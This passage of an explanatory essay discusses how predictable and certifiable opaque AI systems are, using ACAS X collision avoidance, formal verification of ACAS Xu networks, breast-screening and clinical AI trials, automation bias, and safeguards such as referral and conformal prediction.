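Each step reuses the results already computed for the step after it, so the computer never has to list every possible path. Kochenderfer and colleagues say that the real problem has more possible paths than the universe has particles, yet an ordinary desktop computer filled in the roughly 300-megabyte table in about 10 minutes.

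In flight, ACAS X consults the table once a second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it estimates the probability of each possible state and averages the costs, weighted by those probabilities. In the example, suppose that with two steps left the system estimates a 95% chance that the aircraft is two boxes up and a 5% chance that it is one box up. The average cost of staying silent is 0.05 × 20.9 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 1.14, and the average cost of climbing is 0.05 × 1.2 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.01. The system would therefore advise a climb, although the climb is probably unnecessary.

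Some of the results surprised experts. When two aircraft are at nearly the same height, the table sometimes delays its advice, and Kochenderfer and colleagues report that many people who had worked on TCAS for years found this odd. Analysis explains the delay: it isn't yet clear which aircraft will end up higher, and an early guess could send the pilot the wrong way. In other cases the table advises a climb although the aircraft is below the other one, because there is too little time to pass underneath.

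ACAS X is therefore hard to predict, but it is easier to explain than most black boxes because an engineer can print the expected cost of every option and see why one ranked above the others. She can't read the table's millions of entries, but she can plot them and look for strange regions, as the designers did.

The table also changes what the developer has to certify. The aircraft's code only looks up and averages numbers, so engineers can trace it to requirements in the usual way. The complicated behaviour is in the data, and the designers had to support it with evidence from simulations and flight tests.

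### Collision risk and unnecessary alerts

Kochenderfer and colleagues compared an early version of ACAS X with TCAS in simulations. They replayed more than 100,000 recorded encounters that had triggered TCAS and generated others from statistical models of American air traffic. They measured safety with a risk ratio, the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it.

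The ratio was 0.0896 for TCAS and 0.0480 for ACAS X. For every 1,000 near mid-air collisions that would happen with no system, there would be about 90 with TCAS and 48 with ACAS X, which is 46% fewer than with TCAS. The text gives the reduction as 47% in one place and a safety improvement of 54% in another. The 54% looks like a mistake, since it is roughly the share of the risk with TCAS that remains with ACAS X.

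ACAS X also alerted pilots less often than TCAS, which frequently interrupts safe flights. In some situations, more than 80% of TCAS alerts come during normal procedures. About half of the advisories recorded in the United States involved aircraft that were keeping 500 feet apart vertically by sight. ACAS X reduced alerts by 40% overall, by 56% in simulated encounters with 500 feet of separation and by 78% in those with 1,000 feet.

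ACAS X did worse than TCAS when two aircraft approached parallel runways side by side, issuing 2,783 more advisories, an increase of over a third. The pilots know that each aircraft is heading for its own runway, but ACAS X detected only that the two were close together. The designers hadn't included these approaches in the model they used to compute the table, so the table could be optimal for that model and still handle them badly.

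These figures come from the system's own designers and describe a prototype. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports that a later version also had a lower overall risk and alert rate than TCAS, again in simulation. The paper describes a method for finding the most likely ways the system could fail, which an average can hide. RTCA accepted ACAS X as the next standard on 20 September 2018, based on evidence about results across many encounters. A pilot who receives an advisory still hears only what to do.

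### Changing advice that didn't suit pilots

A table with the lowest collision risk could still work badly in the cockpit, because pilots may lose trust in it if its advisories switch from climb to descend, or send them through the other aircraft's altitude for no obvious reason. The designers therefore added penalties for such advisories, including one for reversing direction and one for demanding a faster climb or descent.

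In the invented example, raising the penalty for giving advice from 1 to 70 makes the system wait when the aircraft is one box up with two steps left, because silence now carries a penalty of 83 and a climb 84. The pilot gets fewer alerts, but has less time to react if the aircraft drifts down.

Nobody could calculate the right costs from first principles. In the 2012 work, a team of experts ran the system through all the test encounters, reviewed the results, chose what to improve and had the table recomputed. They did this six times, paying particular attention to reversals and crossings, which should be rare.

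In one simulated encounter, TCAS advised the pilot to descend through the other aircraft's altitude, then reversed to a climb, then weakened that advice. ACAS X issued only "Do not descend". The two aircraft were levelling off 500 feet apart, so the crew probably did not intend to descend, and ACAS X's advice did not change what they were doing.

Some requirements can't be built into the table. Katz and colleagues explain that ACAS X handles these by adding penalties during the lookup, for example to prevent it from advising a descent close to the ground. It uses the same method to coordinate two aircraft. The first to choose tells the other "do not climb" or "do not descend", and a very large penalty then rules out any conflicting advice.

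This tuning let people control the general pattern of advice without having to predict or approve each case. But they could only correct patterns that appeared in the test encounters or that someone thought to look for.

### Compressing the drone version into neural networks

ACAS Xu, the version for large drones, can also advise turns, so it needs more variables and a bigger table. In *Policy Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Lopez and colleagues (2016) trained neural networks to reproduce the table's costs, which reduced more than two gigabytes of data to less than three megabytes.

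The later version that researchers use most has 45 small networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes in the distance between the two aircraft, their directions and their speeds. It scores five outputs: no advice, a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system chooses the output with the lowest score.

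A network only approximates the table. If two options have almost the same score, a small error can put them in the wrong order and change the advice from a left turn to a right turn. The researchers designed the training to put a heavier penalty on errors that could change the best option, which makes such mistakes rarer but doesn't rule them out. Testing can't rule them out either, because the inputs vary continuously and there are always untested values between the tested ones.

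Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and colleagues (2017) built Reluplex, a program that checks whole ranges of inputs at once. Each internal unit in these networks computes max(0, x), so it either passes its value on or gives zero. Reluplex uses the fact that the entire network becomes a linear formula once you fix which units do which.

A network with two such units shows the idea. For an input x between 0 and 1, let the output be

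max(0, 2x − 1) + max(0, 1 − x)

To prove that the output never exceeds 1 for any of the infinitely many possible inputs, it is enough to check two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the first unit gives zero and the output is 1 − x, which lies between 0.5 and 1. If x is larger, both units pass their values on and the output is 2x − 1 + 1 − x = x, which is also at most 1.

Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLU units, each either active or inactive, which gives 2³⁰⁰ combinations, far too many to try. Reluplex leaves most units undecided and splits them into cases only when it has to. It either proves that no input in the range breaks the property or produces an input that does.

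The researchers checked ten properties. One was that a network never recommends silence when another aircraft is straight ahead and flying towards the drone, within a certain range of distances and speeds. Reluplex proved this for 42 networks. Another was that silence never gets the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower. Most of the networks tested for this property failed, and Reluplex found inputs that violated it. Some other checks ran out of time.

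### What does such a proof guarantee?

A successful proof covers every input in the stated range, including ones that no tester would think of, so it is stronger than any test result. It also doesn't require anyone to understand how the network works. An engineer who can't explain any of the network's outputs can still be certain that a particular bad output won't occur in that range, which is a limited kind of output predictability.

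The property may cover a narrower range of situations than it seems to. In the head-on case, the other aircraft is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and both aircraft are flying towards each other at more than 950 feet per second each. They would meet in less than a second, too soon for any turn to help much. The proof doesn't cover the same encounter 20 seconds earlier.

"Not silent" is also a weak requirement, since a network that turned the drone the wrong way would satisfy it. Someone has to choose properties that matter, and ten of them don't completely describe safe behaviour. If engineers could write a complete description, they would be much closer to the detailed requirements that DO-178C calls for.

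A Reluplex proof may also fail to hold for the network on the aircraft, because it assumes exact arithmetic and computers round numbers. Jia and Rinard (2021) found inputs for which rounding made image-recognition networks violate properties that other programs had supposedly proved. Engineers can account for rounding in the proof, but this makes the proof harder.

Each proof also concerns a single lookup, while an encounter involves a series of them. The drone turns, the other aircraft responds, and the network receives new inputs that depend on its earlier advice. To show that the aircraft never collide, engineers need a model of how both move. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) addresses this problem for the vertical version. It uses an ACAS X specification which assumes that a pilot told "Do not climb" responds after five seconds with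 an acceleration of a quarter of gravity. A proof with that assumption does not cover a crew that takes ten seconds, or one that follows the controller instead, as happened at Überlingen.

A regulator could accept these proofs as part of the evidence for a learned system, in place of some of the links that training breaks. But if a wrong advisory could have a hazardous effect, the software would have to meet Level B, and EASA doesn't yet accept trained networks at that level, even if all ten properties were proved.

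## Do people do better with a more accurate system they cannot predict?

Certification evidence mostly concerns what a system does by itself, but the outcome for a patient or passenger also depends on the person who receives the output. A doctor can ignore a correct warning or follow a wrong one, so a hospital that buys a more accurate program doesn't automatically get more accurate care.

How much people need to predict depends on the system's role. If it advises, its user has to judge whether each piece of advice is right. If it acts under supervision, the supervisor has to notice in time that something is about to go wrong. If it acts alone, nobody has to judge individual outputs, but whoever decides to use it needs a good forecast of its overall results.

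### A trial with 106,000 women

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the strongest evidence of benefit for spotting things in images comes from randomised trials in breast screening and colonoscopy. One of these, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to two kinds of breast screening in 2021 and 2022.

One group had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram and the second knows what the first concluded. In the other group, an opaque deep-learning program, Transpara, scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. Two radiologists read the mammograms that scored 10, and one read the rest.

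In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, the radiologists knew the program's score for every mammogram. They first read the images without further help. If the score was 8 or more, they then looked at marks the program had placed on suspicious spots, with no explanation. They were told to recall women in the riskiest 1% for more tests unless the alarm was obviously false.

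| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the gain in cancers found and the 44% cut in readings. The trial's main measure was how many cancers appeared between screenings, because these tend to be more aggressive. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept up to 20% more of them in the AI group. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report that the AI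 group had 12% fewer, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The difference was 11 cancers, which could easily be chance, though Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced "fewer missed cancer cases".

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Taken at face value, this means most of the additional cancers would not have caused symptoms in that time. The next screening would have caught some of them at a later stage, and others might never have harmed anyone. Both kinds count as successes in the rise from 73.8% to 80.5%. The reduction in radiologists' work is easier to interpret because there was no sign of worse results.

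Radiologists could also learn a lot about a woman's odds of having cancer from the program's score. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, Lång and colleagues reported that screening found six cancers in 30,464 women with scores of 1 to 7, and 208 in 2,875 women with a score of 10. A radiologist may not know why a woman scored 10 but can still expect screening to find cancer in about one in 14 women with that score.

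The radiologists often overruled the program. It flagged 490 women as being in the riskiest 1%, and the radiologists recalled 189 of them, of whom 136 had cancer. They did not recall the other 301, although their instructions allowed this only for obvious false alarms.

MASAI shows that an opaque program can improve a screening service that keeps radiologists in charge. It doesn't show how an equally accurate program with explanations would have done, because no group of women was screened with one.

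### Language models and doctors

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAI's 2024 o1 models with doctors in six experiments. Five used written cases. The sixth used the untidy records of 76 real patients from a Boston emergency department, as staff had entered them. The model and two experienced doctors each listed possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other doctors then scored the lists without knowing who or what had produced them.

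| Exact or very close diagnosis | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After an emergency doctor's examination | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| On admission to a ward | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

When patients arrived, the model was right about nine more of them than the better doctor was. By the time they were admitted, its lead had shrunk to two. The 2024 preprint was titled *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the version in *Science* leaves out "Superhuman". That seems right, since two doctors can't represent the best human experts.

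The model also worked only from text, while doctors on duty can see and hear the patient. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, points out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model* that the task was to give a blinded second opinion, not to make decisions in real time. No patient's treatment depended on the model's answer.

One of the written-case experiments reused an earlier trial with 50 doctors and six cases. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Doctors with ordinary reference sources scored 74%, and doctors who could also use GPT-4 scored 76%. Access to GPT-4 therefore added only two points, although GPT-4 alone scored 18 points higher than doctors without it. In that trial the doctors wrote their own questions to GPT-4, while the researchers wrote the prompt used when GPT-4 worked alone, so poor questions may explain part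 of the gap.

The result was different on five cases about how to treat a patient. GPT-4 alone scored 42%, doctors without it scored 34%, and doctors with it scored 41%, so using GPT-4 gave doctors nearly all of its 8-point advantage. How much of a program's advantage doctors gain by using it evidently varies from task to task.

### Accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice

Suppose a doctor working alone reads 80 of 100 scans correctly and a program reads 90 correctly. Each scan has two possible readings. The doctor and the program disagree on 20 scans, and the program is right on 15 of those and the doctor on five. If she always follows the program, she gets 90 right instead of 80. If she could tell which of them was right each time, she would get 95.

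Automation bias leads her to accept wrong readings, so she gets some of the five scans wrong. The opposite error, often called automation neglect or algorithm aversion, is to reject correct advice, and it leads her to get some of the 15 wrong.

To be more accurate than the program, she has to be right more than half the times she overrules it. She is right in only a quarter of all the cases where they disagree. She therefore needs some sign of when the program is likely to fail, but she doesn't need to know what its output will be or why.

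In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read mammograms with a suggested category that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%, so expertise protected them only partly. A real program that was wrong on 30% of mammograms would probably soon lose radiologists' trust, but a program that is rarely wrong gives them even less reason to check its suggestions.

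Training in AI may not prevent doctors from relying on wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave a language model's advice on six written cases to 44 doctors who had all completed a course on using AI. Doctors who received error-free advice scored 84.9%, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%.

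Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite error in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with 180 radiologists who read chest X-rays. The program was more accurate than most of them, but seeing its predictions didn't improve their average accuracy. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, and treated the two as independent although both came from the same image. Predictions made with high confidence improved the radiologists' accuracy, while uncertain ones reduced it. The researchers concluded that it would usually be better to assign each case to either a radiologist or the program than to both together.

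A study with real patients was more encouraging. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) followed nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and interrupted only when it detected a possible problem. According to doctors who reviewed the records, these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the model. Patients' reports of their recovery didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Several of the researchers worked for OpenAI, whose model the clinics used.

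The Nairobi clinicians didn't have to decide when to ask for help or what to ask. That may be why they gained more than the doctors with GPT-4, though the studies differ in too many ways to be sure.

### Do explanations help clinicians catch a faulty model?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations reduce automation bias. If they did, a hospital could use an opaque program and rely on its doctors to catch the errors. In an online experiment, 457 hospital clinicians reviewed written cases with chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing each patient's breathing problems.

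Some of the AI predictions came from a sound model and others from deliberately biased models. One of these diagnosed pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Half of the clinicians also saw a heat map with each prediction. For the biased models, the heat maps highlighted irrelevant areas such as bone, which should have been a warning.

| What clinicians saw | Change from their unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
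|---|---|
| Sound model, prediction only | +2.9 points |
| Sound model, prediction and heat map | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 points |
| Biased model, prediction and heat map | −9.1 points |

Heat maps recovered only about two of the 11 points lost with the biased model, and the difference was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a recovery of 7.2, so a moderate benefit remains possible. Heat maps are also just one kind of explanation. They show which parts of an image influenced the model, but a clinician has to work out that a highlighted bone means the model is estimating the patient's age.

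Explanations in words or simple lists can lead to worse decisions. Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for imaginary patients. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, easily readable explanation, the clinicians chose less accurately than with no recommendation.

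Neither experiment used patients whose treatment depended on the answer, and clinicians may take more care with patients whose treatment does. But both results are consistent with the apartment-price experiment, where seeing a simple model's calculation made people worse at spotting its large mistakes. There is little evidence so far that clinicians who read an explanation of an individual output will notice when that output is wrong.

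### A better update can make the team worse

People can also learn from experience where a program fails, but an update can make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose program predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, so she accepts the predictions she should check.

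To study this, the researchers built a game in which online workers inspected objects for defects with the help of an AI called Marvin. For each object, a player could accept Marvin's answer, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 cents if it was wrong, or work out the correct answer for no reward. Marvin was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer earned nothing on average, and players had to learn which objects Marvin got wrong to make money.

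Suppose Marvin is wrong about the 20 blue squares in a set of 100 objects and right about the other 80. A player who has noticed this accepts only those 80 answers and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%. How much she earns on the next 100 objects depends on which 15 Marvin gets wrong.

| Marvin's errors | Earnings if she keeps her old habits | Earnings once she has relearned |
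|---|---|---|
| Before the update: 20 blue squares | $3.20 | – |
| After a compatible update: 15 of the blue squares | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| After an incompatible update: 15 red circles | $0.20 | $3.40 |

After the incompatible update, she still avoids the blue squares, which Marvin now gets right, and accepts all 15 wrong answers about red circles. She earns 65 × $0.04 − 15 × $0.16 = $0.20. Her experience now lowers her earnings, since someone who had learned nothing and accepted every answer would earn $1.00.

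Bansal and colleagues had players inspect 150 objects and updated Marvin after the first 75. Compatible updates improved the results. After an incompatible update, teams did worse than those that kept the old, less accurate Marvin, because players had to discover the new version's weaknesses. The players learned the outcome of each decision immediately. A doctor might wait a month to learn whether a patient has come back to hospital, so she would take far longer to discover an updated system's weaknesses.

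The researchers define an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. They trained models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The new models were all more accurate as measured by AUC, but their compatibility ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. Ordinary product updates probably change less, since few developers start with only 200 examples.

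Developers can reduce the problem by training the new model to minimise

L + λ × D

Here L is the usual penalty for errors, and D is the same penalty counted only on cases that the old model got right. A larger λ better protects the user's existing knowledge. In the tests, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of accuracy, but high compatibility could reduce accuracy noticeably.

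Medical programs do receive updates. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares Transpara 1.7, the version used in the MASAI trial, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For cancers that appeared between screenings, the share barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%. These totals don't show whether the two versions missed the same cancers. If version 2.1 missed some that 1.7 had found, what a radiologist had learned from 1.7 about when to look harder could mislead her, even though the program had improved overall.

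### What pilots expect the automation to do

Aviation has a longer history of people working with automation. An automation surprise occurs when an aircraft's systems do something the crew didn't expect, or fail to do something the crew expected. A common cause is mode confusion, in which pilots believe a system is in one mode when it is in another. An autopilot can have many modes, and the same control can have different effects in each.

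On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck the sea wall in front of a runway at San Francisco. Three of the 307 people on board died. The National Transportation Safety Board (2014) reconstructed the approach in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall*:

1. The aircraft was too high, so the pilot flying selected a mode that he expected to bring it down faster.
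2. The crew had set a target altitude of 3,000 feet in case they had to abandon the landing. The aircraft was below that, so the automation began to climb.
3. The pilot switched off the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle.
4. In that mode, pulling the levers back put the autothrottle, which normally controls speed, into "hold". It stopped controlling speed.
5. The pilot believed that the autothrottle would still keep the aircraft from flying too slowly. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103, and the crew tried to climb away too late.

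The Board's main finding was that the crew had mismanaged the descent and failed to monitor the speed. It listed the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, along with poor descriptions of them in Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training. EASA had examined the Boeing 787, which has the same exception, and commented that the behaviour would look inconsistent to a pilot.

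The pilot failed to predict what this autothrottle would do because he had the wrong rule in mind, not because it was a black box. Engineers had written its rules by hand, it did the same thing every time, and anyone who knew the rule about "hold" could have predicted its behavior. An explanation after the landing would have been easy to give but would not have helped him.

The crew's display did show "hold", but pilots don't reliably notice such labels. Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens (2007) recorded the eye movements of 20 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*. The pilots mostly watched basic information such as speed and altitude. They often failed to check that the system had accepted a mode they selected, or to notice when it changed mode by itself.

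Pilots can follow an ACAS X advisory without having predicted it. The Asiana crew had to anticipate what the automation would do because they had left part of the flying to it, and a supervisor who doesn't know what a system is about to do can't tell whether she needs to take over.

### Advising, under supervision and alone

How well people do with an advisory system may depend largely on how easily they can check its outputs. A mark on a mammogram directs a radiologist to a spot she can examine herself, but a doctor can't check a figure such as "heart failure: 85%" in the same way. This difference might partly explain why AI support worked well in MASAI and badly in some of the chest X-ray experiments, though one of those experiments used models that the researchers had deliberately broken.

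Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) argue in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that patients may sometimes do better with a less accurate program that their clinicians can understand, because clinicians may refuse to use an opaque one or misuse its outputs. They cite interviews in which some pathologists said that a tool that only points out suspicious areas doesn't have to be very accurate, because they will examine those areas anyway.

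Their argument does show that a hospital can't infer patients' outcomes from a program's accuracy. But to support choosing an interpretable program over a more accurate opaque one, a trial would have to test both with similar clinicians and compare the results. None of these trials did. Refusal also isn't universal, since Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun introducing AI-supported screening.

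Supervising a system that is nearly always right creates another difficulty. In MASAI, radiologists read about 5,000 mammograms with scores of 1 to 7 for every cancer they found. Lång and colleagues assume a rate of 50 mammograms an hour, which works out to 100 hours of reading per cancer. They saw no harmful automation bias in the trial but warn that radiologists could rely too much on the program as they learn that it is safe.

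Supervisors may also lose the skill they need to step in. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced an AI program for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations without the program, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and in 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could account for some of the fall.

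A system that acts alone avoids problems of trust and attention, since nobody has to decide whether to accept each output. MASAI already used a program this way for one decision, as its score assigned 92% of mammograms to one reader instead of two without anyone's approval.

A screening service could go further and let the program clear every woman with a score of 1 to 7. Among the first 80,000 women in the trial, this would have avoided at least 30,464 of the 46,345 readings in the AI group and missed at most six of the 244 cancers found in that group. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, suggests that a program could replace both radiologists at the first reading. The trade publication AuntMinnie reports that the AI alone performed about as well as two radiologists in that trial.

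In both trials, however, radiologists still read every mammogram. Their judgement also limited false alarms. If the program in MASAI had recalled all 490 women in the riskiest 1% by itself, another 301 women would have had further tests, increasing recalls by 35%. Some of these women may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the trial didn't test them.

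## What safeguards can replace case-by-case explanation?

An operator can limit the harm from unpredicted outputs without explaining them, for example by restricting where a system is used or sending doubtful cases to a person. But preventing harm is only one reason to want an explanation. A patient may need one to contest a decision, an engineer to find the cause of an error, and a court to decide who was to blame. A safeguard that prevents most errors may do little to meet these needs.

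### Staying inside the operating envelope

The most basic safeguard is to use a system only where tests have shown that it performs well enough. The label of the American eye-screening program, for example, excludes people already diagnosed with retinopathy. Within these limits, a clinic can expect roughly the error rate that the tests found, provided that its patients resemble those in the tests and that somebody notices when a patient falls outside the limits.

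Noticing is harder when the input is a stream of images. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, use the example of a network that finds the runway in photographs taken during landing. They sort the possible checks by what each one examines:

- **The operating conditions.** Are the aircraft's position, its speed and the weather within the limits that the designers set?
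- **The input.** Does the photograph differ from the training images, perhaps because of unusual light or an unfamiliar object?
- **The network.** Does its internal activity or its output suggest an error, such as a runway that disappears from one frame to the next?

A network can fail in good weather on an approach its designers planned for, so checking the conditions isn't enough. Comparing photographs with the training data gives only a rough idea of where the errors are, since networks sometimes fail on familiar-looking images and succeed on strange ones. Dario and colleagues add that if nobody can fully specify a task, its envelope is hard to specify too.

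A clear operating envelope helps a court assign blame. If a hospital uses a program on a child when the label says adults only, the hospital is probably at fault. But an adult who gets a wrong diagnosis within the envelope learns nothing about why it happened and gains no new grounds to contest it.

### Referring doubtful cases to a doctor

Referral sorts cases individually rather than by general conditions. The system decides the cases in which its confidence is high and refers the rest to a person. The kidney-allocation system referred 6.5% of kidneys in this way.

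Suppose a hospital's system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. The hospital refers the 100 cases with the lowest confidence to a doctor, who gets 10% of them wrong.

| | Errors by the system | Errors by the doctor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No referral | 50 | – | 50 |
| The 100 referred cases hold 35 of the system's errors | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| The 100 referred cases hold 5 of the system's errors | 45 | 10 | 55 |

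Referring low-confidence cases to the doctor halves the errors if low confidence is a good sign of error. If the confidence figures don't separate errors from correct answers, the 100 referred cases are no different from a random sample, and the system gets only five of them wrong. The doctor gets ten wrong, so the hospital pays for her time and ends up with five more errors.

The break-even point is ten errors, the number the doctor makes herself. Her 10% error rate may also be too optimistic, because scans that confuse a program may confuse a doctor too. If she got 35 of the 100 difficult scans wrong, the total would be back at 50. Even when referral works well, 15 errors remain among the 900 cases that no doctor checks.

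A study led by Verboom shows how much the confidence measure matters. The team simulated a screening service in which a program decides on a mammogram by itself if its uncertainty is low, and two radiologists read the rest. According to The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI approach with uncertainty quantification for mammography reading*, the program's AUC was 0.96 on mammograms with low uncertainty and 0.87 on the others. Radiologists read only 61.9% of the mammograms, and the service found as many cancers and recalled about as many women as standard double reading.

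*AI guided hybrid reading maintains mammography accuracy* reports that the program recalled 52.8 women per 1,000, more than twice as many as two radiologists did, when it decided every case and had to find about as many cancers as they did. Under a simpler scheme that ignored uncertainty and sent the mammograms with the highest cancer scores to radiologists, they would have had to read 91.1% of the mammograms to match standard results.

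A program can be worse than radiologists overall and still improve a service that uses it selectively. *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* reports such a case from a simulation on past mammograms. Used alone, the program found a share of cancers 2.6 percentage points lower than a radiologist's. When the program sorted 63% of the mammograms automatically and referred the rest to a radiologist, the share found was 2.6 points higher than the radiologist's alone.

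### Referral in real screening programmes

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports the German PRAIM study, which tested this approach on working radiologists and followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. The program, made by Vara, tagged a mammogram "normal" if it was very unlikely to show cancer. If the program rated a mammogram highly suspicious but the radiologist had judged it clear, an alert prompted her to look again. The program gave her no help with mammograms that fell between these two categories.

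With the program, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the program, so the study wasn't randomised. The researchers, some of whom work for Vara, adjusted the figures to account for that choice. More than half of the gain came from very early cancers confined to the milk ducts, some of which might never have caused harm. The increase in invasive cancers was small enough to be due to chance.

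Radiologists still read every mammogram in PRAIM, so Eisemann and colleagues could also estimate the effect of skipping the 56.7% tagged "normal". They calculate that the service would still have found 16.7% more cancers than standard screening and recalled 15% fewer women. Among the 154,891 women with a "normal" tag in the AI group, radiologists found only 20 cancers, or about one per 7,700 women.

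That figure may be too reassuring. In the comparison group, radiologists couldn't see the tags and found 25 cancers among 107,164 women whom the program would have tagged "normal", or about one in 4,300. The difference could be due to chance or to differences between the two groups of women, but seeing the tag may also have led radiologists to miss cancers. They typically spent 16 seconds on a mammogram tagged "normal", about half as long as on an untagged one.

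In a Spanish study called AITIC, radiologists did not read mammograms that AI rated low-risk. According to the abstract reproduced by Institut national du cancer (2026), France's national cancer agency, this cut radiologists' work by 63.6% and raised detection from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. It also increased recalls by 14.8%, so it failed the study's test of being no worse than standard screening on that measure. Allegretto, in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, notes that the share of recalled women who had cancer held steady, but because more women were recalled, more healthy women went through further tests.

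Other kinds of scan offer similar reductions in radiologists' work. The review *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* finds that programs could sort about 42% of chest X-rays without a radiologist. Their average sensitivity was 97.8%, so they would miss about 22 of every 1,000 abnormal X-rays.

A woman can ask the radiologist who read her mammogram for reasons, but if the program cleared it by itself, nobody can give her any. The Radiological Society of North America reports Verboom's estimate that the program would make 19% of recall decisions without a radiologist, although most women want at least one to read their mammogram. Verboom suggests that radiologists could review those recalls too. Every recalled woman would then have someone to question, but this wouldn't help a woman whose cancer the program had missed.

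### A set of answers instead of one

Conformal prediction turns a program's confidence scores into a list of possible answers. The user chooses how often the list must contain the right one. The program can be a black box, and its scores don't have to be calibrated.

Suppose a program gives probabilities for three causes of breathlessness: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. A hospital wants lists that include the true cause 80% of the time. It proceeds as follows:

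1. It collects nine past patients whose true diagnosis is known and whose records played no part in training the program.
2. It runs the program on each patient and notes the probability given to the *true* diagnosis. From highest to lowest, these are 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10.
3. It adds one to the number of patients and multiplies by the target: 10 × 0.8 = 8. (It would round a fraction up.) The eighth figure is 0.30, which becomes the threshold.
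4. For each new patient, it lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30.

If the program gives a new patient 0.50 for pneumonia, 0.35 for heart failure and 0.15 for chronic lung disease, the list contains pneumonia and heart failure. A patient with 0.92 for pneumonia gets a list containing only pneumonia.

The method works because, if the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, the probability assigned to his true diagnosis is equally likely to take any of the ten places in a ranking of all ten patients. In eight of those places it is above the threshold, so the list has an 8 in 10 chance of containing the true diagnosis.

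A higher target makes the lists longer. For 90%, the threshold falls to 0.10 and the first patient's list includes all three diagnoses, so the doctor learns nothing from it. For 95%, step 3 requires a tenth figure when there are only nine, so every list must include all three diagnoses. The hospital would need at least 19 past patients to avoid this.

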